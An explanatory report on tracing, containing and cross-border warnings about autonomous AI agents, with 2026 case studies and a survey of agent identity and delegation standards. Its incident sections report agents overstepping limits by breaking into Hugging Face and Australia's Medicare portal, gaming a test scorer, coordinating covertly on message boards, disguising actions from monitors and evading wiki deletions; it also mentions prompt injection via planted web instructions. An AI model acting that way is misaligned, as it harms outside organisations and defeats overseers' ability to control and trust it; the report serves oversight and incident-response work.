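# Tracing and Containing Autonomous AI Agents Across Borders, and Emergency Channels Between Governments

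## What tracing, containing and warning mean when an agent acts abroad

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software, accounts and networks. Because it works over the internet, it can act on computers in a country where neither the company that built it nor the one that deployed it has any presence. When that happens, someone has to trace the action to the agent and whoever is behind it, contain the agent, and warn that country's government before it draws the wrong conclusion.

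Suppose a freight company in country A sets an agent to collect shipping prices, running it on computers rented in country B. A few hours later, the agent gets into the booking system of a port in country C without authorization and begins copying records, because the prices there are more complete than the published ones. Nobody at the freight company asked for this or knows about it. The port's engineers see an intruder with an IP address in country B.

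### Who sees what, and who can stop what

The freight company is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent to work. A language model drives the agent. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and usually also serves it, which means running it on its own machines and letting customers send it text over the internet. In this example the developer is also in country A, though it could be in a fourth country. The host is the owner of the rented computers in B, and the port is the affected service.

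| Party | What it sees | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (A) | The goal it set, the agent's instructions and tools, and whatever records its own software keeps | The agent, its tools and its accounts |
| Developer (A) | Every call to the model, with the text, the time and the customer account | The account's access to the model |
| Host (B) | Who rents the machine, how busy it is, which addresses it connects to | The machine and its network connection |
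| Affected service (C) | What the agent does on its own systems, and from which accounts and addresses | Those accounts, its own passwords and its own machines |
| Governments of A, B and C | What companies report and what their own agencies pick up | Little directly; each can give orders to parties on its own territory |

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call the split between the affected service and the developer an observability gap. The port has a record of what the agent did but no customer name. The developer sees only the text that passes in and out of its model, so it cannot tell which of its many customers was using the agent, and a complaint that someone copied records at three in the morning gives it almost nothing to search for. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was in the same position as the port. Its *Security incident disclosure*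 (2026) reports that it had logged more than 17,000 events from an intrusion by agents and still did not know which model drove them.

The developer's row in the table applies only while the developer runs the model. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it without the developer. If the freight company had downloaded a model with published weights and installed it on the machines in B, the developer would see no calls and have no account to close. If a separate company serves a published model to paying customers, that company has the logs and can shut off access. Chocron and colleagues built their tracing method for models that someone else serves, and they exclude agents that run wholly on the operator's own infrastructure.

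Governments have a different problem, which is that their powers stop at the border. Country A can give orders to the operator and the developer, and country B can give orders to the host. Country C, the only one with a victim, has no authority over any of these three parties.

None of this arises inside a single organisation. A company that lets an agent repair its own network has sole authority over the arrangement and can use every control itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, cautions that companies may wrongly believe they have this sole authority. If a firm builds a system for human customers or suppliers and one of them starts using an agent, the system then includes an agent that the firm does not govern. The port is in roughly the same situation, except that it did not invite the outside party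 to use its system.

### The terms

There is no settled definition of "agent". Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, thinks a fixed one would soon go out of date and instead uses five features: autonomy, tool use, multi-step action, influence on the surroundings, and adaptability. The European Union's data protection supervisor defines agents as systems that pursue a goal with little human involvement and without step-by-step instructions, whereas other AI systems perform isolated tasks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition and concludes that anyone investigating an incident with an agent has to reconstruct a path. An incident with an ordinary AI system may involve only one input and one output, but one with an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads. In the freight case, the agent's goal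 was a list of prices, and the port was a step it found along the way.

An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, as distinct from the model behind it. The distinction matters most when someone wants to stop an agent. If the freight company runs forty instances, stopping the one in the port leaves thirty-nine running with the same goal. Withdrawing the model would stop all forty, but it would also cut off every other customer who uses it.

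Traceability is the ability to establish which agent instance did what, and for whom. This requires linking the action to the instance and the instance to its operator, and an investigator can have either link without the other. For example, the host in B may name its customer within the hour, before anyone knows which of the forty instances copied the records or what else that instance did that night.

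Containment means keeping an agent inside its permitted environment, or stopping it and removing its access once it is outside. Removing access is easy to forget, but any password the instance in the port has copied still works after the instance stops, and another instance can use it.

An incident channel is an agreed line of communication, with named contacts and procedures, that governments use to warn each other of incidents. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up for AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

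### How an agent differs from a human intruder or a worm

Tracing an agent is in some ways much like tracing a person. Chocron and colleagues concede that agents are no more anonymous than people, since they act through the same accounts and networks and leave similar marks. Investigators can already follow a single intrusion to its source with platform records, payment trails and court orders. The difficulty is volume, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, each with its own permissions and delays, while one operator can run many agents at once and one task can start further agents and sessions. Chocron and colleagues cite a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Most of those agents will never cause problems abroad, but even a tiny rate of accidents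 would give investigators a lot of work.

Like agents, computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help, are fast and numerous and can act in ways their authors did not intend. By most accounts, the Morris worm of 1988 spread much further than the student who wrote it had planned. But a classic worm repeats a fixed set of moves, so defenders who capture one copy can learn to block the rest. An agent works out its next move from what it finds. Pustozerova and colleagues note that agents combine tools, other agents and outside data while they run, so the conditions that produce an incident may never have existed during testing. Blocking what the agent did at the first port may therefore do little to protect the second.

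The freight company's agent is easier to stop than a worm in one respect. A worm carries its whole program with it, but the agent needs the developer's model for every step, so if the developer closes the account, the agent halts wherever its machine is. This is probably the best single way to stop the agent, but it isn't available when the agent runs on weights that the operator holds.

Intent is also harder to judge when an agent is involved. A person who breaks into a port knows they did it, but an agent's operator may first hear of the break-in from the victim. Chocron and colleagues describe several ways an operator with a legitimate purpose can cause harm. A badly configured price-monitoring agent floods another company's service with requests. An agent told to reduce cancellations finds that making customers feel guilty works, and escalates to harassment. A third agent reads a web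 page containing planted instructions and starts sending out data it should have kept private. This last case is hard to classify as an accident or an attack, because the operator is innocent but someone else, possibly in a third country, planted the instructions.

Long tasks make such accidents more likely. Mohanty quotes an industry leader's rule of thumb that the risk is the probability of an error multiplied by the number of steps. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one error per thousand steps, a 500-step task has about a 39% chance of at least one error. The rule of thumb gives 50%, which is close enough for a warning. In practice the steps are not independent. An early mistake affects everything after it, which is how an agent searching for prices can end up in a port's private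 records.

### Why the three mechanisms need one another

The port's own engineers can close the account that the agent used, change passwords and rebuild machines, much as Hugging Face did. That ends the intrusion at this port, but the agent is still running in B with the same goal and could try to break into other ports.

To stop the agent at its source, somebody has to ask the operator, the developer or the host. Without a trace, the port can identify only the host, from the address in B. The host could switch off the machine and name its customer, if it is willing to do this for a foreign company it has never dealt with or if a court in B orders it to. But if the host wipes the machine to contain the agent, it also deletes records needed for the trace. Saving them first takes time, during which the agent may still be at work.

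Meanwhile, the government of C will first suspect B, whose only involvement is that a data centre is on its territory. If the trail then leads to A, C has to decide whether it faces an accident or an operation by A's intelligence service using a freight company as cover. Suspecting an operation would have some basis. Chocron and colleagues cite a case in which a group with suspected Chinese state backing ran an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets through Claude Code, a coding agent from the American developer Anthropic. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how the American or Chinese government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country.

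International law gives C only modest help. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. But states arguably have a duty of care over the agents they let companies develop and deploy on their territory, and this covers malfunctions as well as misuse. That duty is open to dispute, but if it exists, A may have an obligation to C to try to prevent or limit the harm, even though A did not attack anyone.

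A warning from A could settle the matter faster than a legal argument, but A can pass on only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. In the freight case, C would get a warning only if the company or the developer told A's government and that government then told C.

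Even a prompt warning is only a claim, since a government that had launched an attack would also call it an accident. Tracing and containment can make the claim believable by providing a record of the instructions the freight company really gave and by stopping the agent when A says it will stop.

### The response time

If each step has to wait for the one before it, the time from the agent's first forbidden action to its last is a sum:

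Response time = time to detect + time to attribute + time to decide + time to notify + time to stop

Detection ends when someone notices the agent in the port, and attribution ends when someone connects it to the freight company's account. The people in charge then decide whether the matter is serious and whom to tell. They notify the governments concerned and whoever can switch the agent off, and that person or organization switches it off.

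In a hypothetical incident, detection takes six hours, attribution 48, the decision to act twelve, notification four and stopping the agent one, for a total of 71 hours. A perfect off switch would save only one hour, while cutting attribution to eight hours would save 40. Harm grows with the total time and the number of copies, so 40 instances that each take 100 actions an hour would take 284,000 actions in 71 hours, and more if they started further instances. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case in which OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the two were linked on 20 July.

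Some steps can overlap, so the true figure is smaller than the sum. The port can close the account in the first minute, and the host can freeze the machine before anyone in A has held a meeting. Governments and companies can also settle part of the decision in advance by agreeing on what counts as serious. Machines can do some of the stopping. Pustozerova and colleagues describe ISO/IEC 8200, an international standard on making AI systems controllable, which requires a controller outside the system but deliberately does not require that controller to be human. The reason they give is that people mostly cannot observe or interpret the changes inside such a system in time to step in.

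Only the first four terms count toward the warning, but they must total less than the time C's government takes to reach a conclusion and act on it. A could warn C before attribution is complete that an agent from A's territory may be in C's systems and that A is checking. That would save the longest term in the example, but A would risk accepting responsibility for somebody else's agent.

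## What happened in the agent incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, agents that AI developers were testing or training broke into the systems of outside organisations. The two cases with the fullest public record, an attack on Hugging Face and a breach of an Australian government website, both involve OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents and ran them on its own research systems. It therefore already held the records that, in the freight example, the port would have to collect from three foreign companies. Even so, OpenAI took nine days to tell Hugging Face and 83 days to tell the Australian government.

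### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some exercises in the test were impossible, which its developers had not realised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry by a research organisation, found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible exercises.

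According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the trouble began on 8 May, two months before the attack. An agent in a training run could not reach files that its task required, and it tried unsuccessfully to get them by breaking into an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note on the same server asking for a file it needed, and from 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden connections.

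In May, agents also used other people's Hugging Face accounts, logging in with tokens that the owners had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later attack.

The first alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Late on 4 July the volume of agent activity brought the server down. A second alert the next day led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

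Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time, but concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI had detected the behaviour and attributed it to its own test two weeks before the attack, so the failure was in deciding how to respond.

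On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. That evening one of them started a new message board, which more than 50 others joined within a few hours. METR found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July another posted credentials it had found online for Hugging Face accounts, and the attack began in earnest on Saturday 11 July. By that afternoon about 700 agents, most of those then active on the board, were taking part, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

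The agents ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack then wound down. OpenAI did not yet know about it. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a post by forum user skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. According to that reconstruction, the agents were inside the company's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days.

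Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July. It said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and had already told law enforcement, but could not say whose agents were responsible. By then, its engineers and AI tools had closed the way in. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, about agents in its own research network. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the same storage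 account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident for at least a day without knowing it.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Stopping the model took longer than attributing the attack to it. OpenAI halted the active ExploitGym tests shortly after investigating the alert and blocked the test altogether on 20 July, but staff did not report until 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. They found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. The attack on Hugging Face had ended long before then, but the episode suggests that a developer asked to stop a model everywhere at once may first have to find out where it is running.

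The first public account was wrong, or at least incomplete, about why the agents went to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that they had gone there to obtain test solutions. METR concluded five weeks later that they seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check their method and disqualify them. In either case, they were trying to cheat on a test. An early account can still help a victim work out whose agents to look for, even if some details are wrong.

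METR has strong evidence of what the agents did. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, but METR says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in roughly 7% of those METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale.

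METR did not examine how OpenAI detected and responded to the incident, and it did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The dates when OpenAI's staff learned about the message board and the compromised server therefore come only from OpenAI. But OpenAI reported that it missed two alerts, an unflattering detail that a company would be unlikely to invent.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

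Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and nobody noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. This case is the only one of these incidents with a detailed public record from the side that was warned.

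OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

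| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline | 88 |
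| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. Counting from 18 June to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days, but the delay was 83 days when both dates are taken in the same time zone.

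Detection took at most 54 of those days. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search billions of past agent runs. Attribution took almost no extra time, since the evidence was in OpenAI's own records. But after recording the breach, OpenAI took at least 29 more days to send the email. By then there was no agent left to stop, but anyone else could still have found the flaw it had used until the portal went offline.

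OpenAI's choice of address added to the delay. It emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security problems, and referred to a "security vulnerability". The agency checked this inbox once a day, according to Guardian Australia, as relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian news report. According to the same report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, almost three weeks after OpenAI had a record of the breach, but the breach did not come up. The report does not establish whether Altman knew about the breach.

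The Australian side was also slow to respond once the email had arrived. Staff opened it after almost 36 hours, a weekend passed, and the agency spent Monday and part of Tuesday confirming that the flaw was real. It rated the incident as low impact. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, heard about it from her advisers on 17 September, and her office informed the Prime Minister's office two days later. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched that year, had still heard nothing on the afternoon of 19 September, when one of Gallagher's staff texted to ask whether the agency had involved it. The agency's security chief replied that the first priority had been to verify and fix the problem.

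By this time the minister's office was also worried about publicity. On 18 September a staff member saw news reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents overseas and would soon publish more. The security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month.

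At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and gave two reasons for the delay. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties even when its information was incomplete.

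There is some evidence that it has. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to a further breach within 48 hours, a speed Kwon attributed to new real-time monitoring of models in training. One case is weak evidence, particularly as the company was under close scrutiny in Australia at the time, but it suggests that much of the earlier delay was avoidable.

### Cases with a thinner record

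Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have hacked other organisations' websites, according to Information Age. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and had found no breaches of Australian government websites, KBC reports.

In another case, OpenAI's agents used someone else's website for their own purposes, though they are not known to have broken into anything. DseWiki is a little-used German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. Fortune (2026) reports that agents used it as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits in which they exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others how to get around the deletions. These details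 come from a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which is a clue to who was behind them, though anyone can pick such a name.

OpenAI has confirmed the "wiki incident", which makes the basic story credible but does not establish how many edits there were or what they contained. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* notes that the company discussed it publicly only after Reuters had published a story. OpenAI said at the time that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by models in training, testing or use. The moderators could see and delete the pages, but they had no obvious way to tell whether they were dealing with spammers, vandals or a developer's experiment that had gone wrong.

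### How long the warnings took

The table compares the four OpenAI cases. Days are counted from the start of the main activity, except in the wiki case, where they are counted from the moderators' first deletions in June to the Fortune report of 7 September.

| Incident | Date of action in 2026 | Who detected it | Days to attribution | Days to notice | Border crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 9 | 9 | None known; both companies are American |
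| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | At most 54 | 83 | United States to Australia |
| New South Wales government | About the start of October | OpenAI | At most 2 | At most 2 | United States to Australia |
| DseWiki | About two months, including part of June | The wiki's moderators | About 70 to 100 | No public statement before the press reports | Probably United States to Germany |

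Attribution was slow at Hugging Face because the victim and the developer each held half of the evidence. In the Medicare case, OpenAI held all the evidence and still took at least 29 days to pass it on. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, but it would have helped Services Australia little unless OpenAI had also checked its records sooner and told someone.

The best-documented attack is a poor test of how well countries warn each other, because both companies were American and the victim published what it knew within days. No government had to ask another for anything. The agents used accounts at four other online services during the attack, two of them to relay or store data, but OpenAI has not said where those services are.

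These figures probably understate the typical delay, because the table cannot include breaches that nobody has found yet, and those delays are still growing. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it was still searching through runs going back to November 2025. That search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

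Most of what is known also comes from the company whose agents caused the harm, and outsiders have had little chance to check it. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived anyone. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower ones that would make the basic facts public sooner.

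In all four cases, a large developer was running its own agents and kept records it could search afterwards. If the agent in the Medicare portal had been running from downloaded weights on machines rented by a small company, there might have been no records and nobody looking for them.

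## How an agent can identify itself and its operator

An agent identifier is a unique label, which others can check, for an agent instance. If each account had carried one, the moderators of DseWiki could have found out in seconds whose agents these were and whom to ask to stop them.

The labels that services already use don't identify agents and their operators well. IP addresses change, and several users may share one. A login token or an API key (a password for software) usually works at only one service, so two services can't use it to tell that the same agent visited both. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that such tokens don't link an agent to any further agents it starts. Many agents don't have their own login. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities,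 while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and the rest let them use people's credentials.

### Issuing, signing and checking

An issuer first registers an agent instance and gives it an identifier. The issuer could be the developer, the operator's own IT department, a cloud company or a public registry. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance. The freight company's forty agents would share the system part and differ in the instance part, so the port could report exactly one of them. The identifier would come with information such as a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that started this one or that it started. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, has similar fields for the type of agent,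 the model and its version, the provider and the instance.

Somebody also has to check who the operator is and link that person or company to the agent. Chan and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding and compare it to licence plates. Everyone can see the number on a car, but only some authorities can look up the owner, and an agent's identifier could work the same way.

The agent then receives a credential, a signed digital statement of what it may do, where, and until when. The freight company's agent might get permission to read published prices at one port until six in the evening. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing such permissions as a list of resources, because ordinary software can enforce "read-only access to this table" exactly, whereas a language model might interpret "don't touch sensitive data" differently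 from the person who wrote it. The paper suggests letting a model translate the user's instructions into formal rules for the user to approve, but acknowledges that users may miss mistakes in the translation.

Once it has the credential, the agent signs each request it sends. A public-key signature uses a pair of large numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature for each request, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits that request. Without the private key, it is practically impossible to produce a valid signature for a different request.

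A toy version of RSA, a widely used signing method, shows the arithmetic. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the message is the number 4. The agent calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16, the signature. The port calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves 4, the same as the message. If someone changed the message to 5 on the way, the port's calculation would still give 4, and the port would reject the request. These keys are insecure because anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. Signing software also turns a long request into a number of fixed length before signing.

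A signature remains mathematically valid forever, so someone could copy a signed request and resend it. To prevent this, the agent can include the time and a random number in what it signs, and the port accepts each random number only once. Chan and colleagues (2024) consider several other attacks. Encrypting the connection stops anyone from altering an identifier on its way to the port, and the issuer's signature exposes forged identifiers. If the instance signs each request with its own key, nobody can attach its identifier to a different agent without stealing that key.

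When a request arrives, the port looks up the issuer's public key and checks the credential, then checks the agent's own signature on the request. It also checks that the credential is still valid and covers the request. If the agent misbehaves, the port sends the identifier to the issuer's contact on record. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that malfunctions at several websites at once. Each site can block it separately, but if they all report the same identifier to the company running the agent, that company can see the pattern and shut the agent down. They acknowledge that the company might not respond. It might also be as slow as Services Australia was to open OpenAI's warning.

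### A delegation chain, link by link

A delegation chain is the record of who authorised an agent and which further agents it authorised. Each link should grant no more rights than the one before it, a rule that Otsuka and colleagues call scope attenuation. Otherwise an agent could get around its limits by starting another agent with more rights.

Suppose a manager at the freight company authorises a planning agent at nine in the morning, and the planning agent authorises a price agent to do part of the work.

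| Credential for | Signer | Permission | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Manager | Read published prices and request quotes at the ports in C and D | 18:00 |
| Price agent | Planning agent | Read published prices at the port in C | 12:00 |

At ten, the price agent sends the port in C a signed request for its price list, with both credentials attached. The port first checks that an issuer vouches for the manager's key. It then confirms that the manager signed the planning agent's credential and that the planning agent signed the price agent's. Next, it checks that the price agent's permission falls within the planning agent's: C is one of the two permitted ports, the planning agent may read prices, and the price agent's permission ends at noon, before the planning agent's ends at six. Finally, it checks the price agent's signature on the request and confirms that nobody has revoked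 either credential.

If the price agent asks for private booking records, the port refuses because the agent's credential doesn't cover them. The port would also refuse if the planning agent had added permission to access booking records to that credential, because the manager never gave the planning agent any right to them.

At half past ten the manager notices that the planning agent is making mistakes and revokes its credential. The issuer adds the credential to a revocation list. The next time the port checks the list, it finds that the first link has been revoked and rejects the price agent too, even though the price agent's own credential is not on the list. If the manager had revoked only the price agent's credential, the planning agent could have authorised a replacement.

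How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how often the port checks the list. If the port checks at every request, the revocation takes effect immediately, but the port can't serve anyone while the issuer's server is down. If it uses a copy of the list that is up to 15 minutes old, forty agents that each take 100 actions an hour can take another 1,000 actions in total. If it never checks the list and relies on expiry dates, the same forty agents can take 96,000 actions if their credentials have 24 hours left. Short-lived credentials limit the damage without a list, but an agent on a long task has to renew its credential repeatedly. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, warns that people who face too many requests for approval start approving them without reading.

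Revocation closes only those doors where someone checks the credential, and the price agent itself keeps running.

South and colleagues propose building such chains from existing login technology. The user has an ordinary identity token, the agent has a token describing it, and the user signs a delegation token that refers to both. The delegation token contains an expiry time or an address where services can check whether it has been revoked. They add a confirmation step for agents that belong to different organisations. For example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for figures, and the accounting agent replies with a formal statement of how it interprets the permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one table. The user or the project management agent approves this before any data moves, and both sides keep a record.

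Such a record would have legal uses. Under the doctrine of apparent authority in American agency law, a company may have to answer for acts that outsiders reasonably believed it had authorised. South and colleagues argue that a signed chain would let outsiders check this authority instead of guessing. In the freight case, A's government could support its claim that the break-in was an accident by showing C's government a credential that covered only published prices. This would be helpful but not conclusive, because an operator planning an attack could sign a harmless credential and privately give the agent different instructions.

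According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed standard covers chains with more than one step, so no service yet has a standard way to check the whole chain in this example. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) adds that agents that pass tasks and credentials to one another rarely verify those relationships cryptographically. Today the port would more likely see only the price agent's login, or the manager's login with no sign that an agent was using it. South wants agents to stop impersonating users in this way and to act explicitly on their behalf, with both the agent and the user identifiable.

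### What is in use and what is still on paper

The table sorts the main efforts by how far they had got in 2026.

| Effort | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Lets a user give software limited access to an account without sharing the password | In wide use, for one step of delegation |
| SPIFFE | Gives each running program a short-lived certificate | In use, but doesn't cover permissions |
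| HTTP Message Signatures | Signs individual web requests | Published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF); some companies sign their agents' requests with it |
| AIMS | Combines existing standards into a scheme for agents | Individual submission to an IETF working group; security sections unfinished in April |
| Agent identity project of NIST, the American standards institute | Prepares guidance on identifying and authorising agents | Concept paper |
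| Decentralised identifiers | Let owners create identifiers without a central registrar | Published web standard; the agent schemes described here are proposals |
| OIDC-A | Adds agent fields to the OpenID Connect login standard | Proposal |
| South and colleagues' delegation tokens | Link a user, an agent and a permission | Paper |
| Chan and colleagues' IDs | Identify instances and link them to incidents and related agents | Paper |
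| Singapore Consensus | States traceable identity as a principle | Expert guidance without a technical format |

"Log in with Google" buttons use OAuth and OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth. South finds that OAuth works well for agents inside one organisation's systems, where a single administrator decides whom to trust. It works less well when an agent crosses into another organisation, runs for a long time without its user or serves several people at once. The freight agent could do all three. SPIFFE can prove that a particular program is running on a particular machine, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that it authenticates only the container, not what is inside it.

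Signed web requests come closest to what the port needs. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its web requests using the HTTP Message Signatures standard. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, uses parts of the same standard in a system called Web Bot Auth. The website checks the signature against a public key published by the agent's company, so the website and the company don't need accounts with a common login provider. The port could therefore confirm that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but it would still have to ask OpenAI which customer was using the agent.

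NIST's project is at an earlier stage. Otsuka and colleagues note that its concept paper identifies five areas of work but gives no instructions a company could follow. A related American programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, started in February 2026.

Decentralised identifiers are meant to work without a registrar or login provider. The owner creates a pair of keys and derives the identifier from the public one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an issuer signs credentials for the agent. The agent presents them to a service, which checks them against a shared registry, usually a blockchain, that also records revocations. The paper argues that a central registrar is a poor fit for agents that people can copy and delete within seconds across platforms that don't trust one another. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic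 AI* (2025) also includes a directory for finding agents, and zero-knowledge proofs with which an agent could prove that its operator had passed an identity check without revealing the operator's name.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes decentralised identifiers as more resilient than central registration but harder to build and coordinate. South and colleagues prefer a mixture of the two, because OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens. That seems more realistic for the next few years, since an identifier is useful only at services that recognise it.

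The 2026 Singapore Consensus is more general than any of these designs. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its companion report on agents makes traceable identity one of ten principles. Under this principle, agents should have unique, verifiable identifiers and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. A planning agent could then issue a narrower credential to a price agent but couldn't hand over its own.

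The principle also makes the model's developer responsible for supplying verifiable information about the model and reporting major changes to it. The agent's builder sets up the system that issues credentials, and whoever deploys the agent renews and withdraws them. Cloud companies tie each credential to the environment where the agent is supposed to run, so a thief can't use a stolen credential elsewhere. Google Cloud already does this.

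### Agents that will not identify themselves

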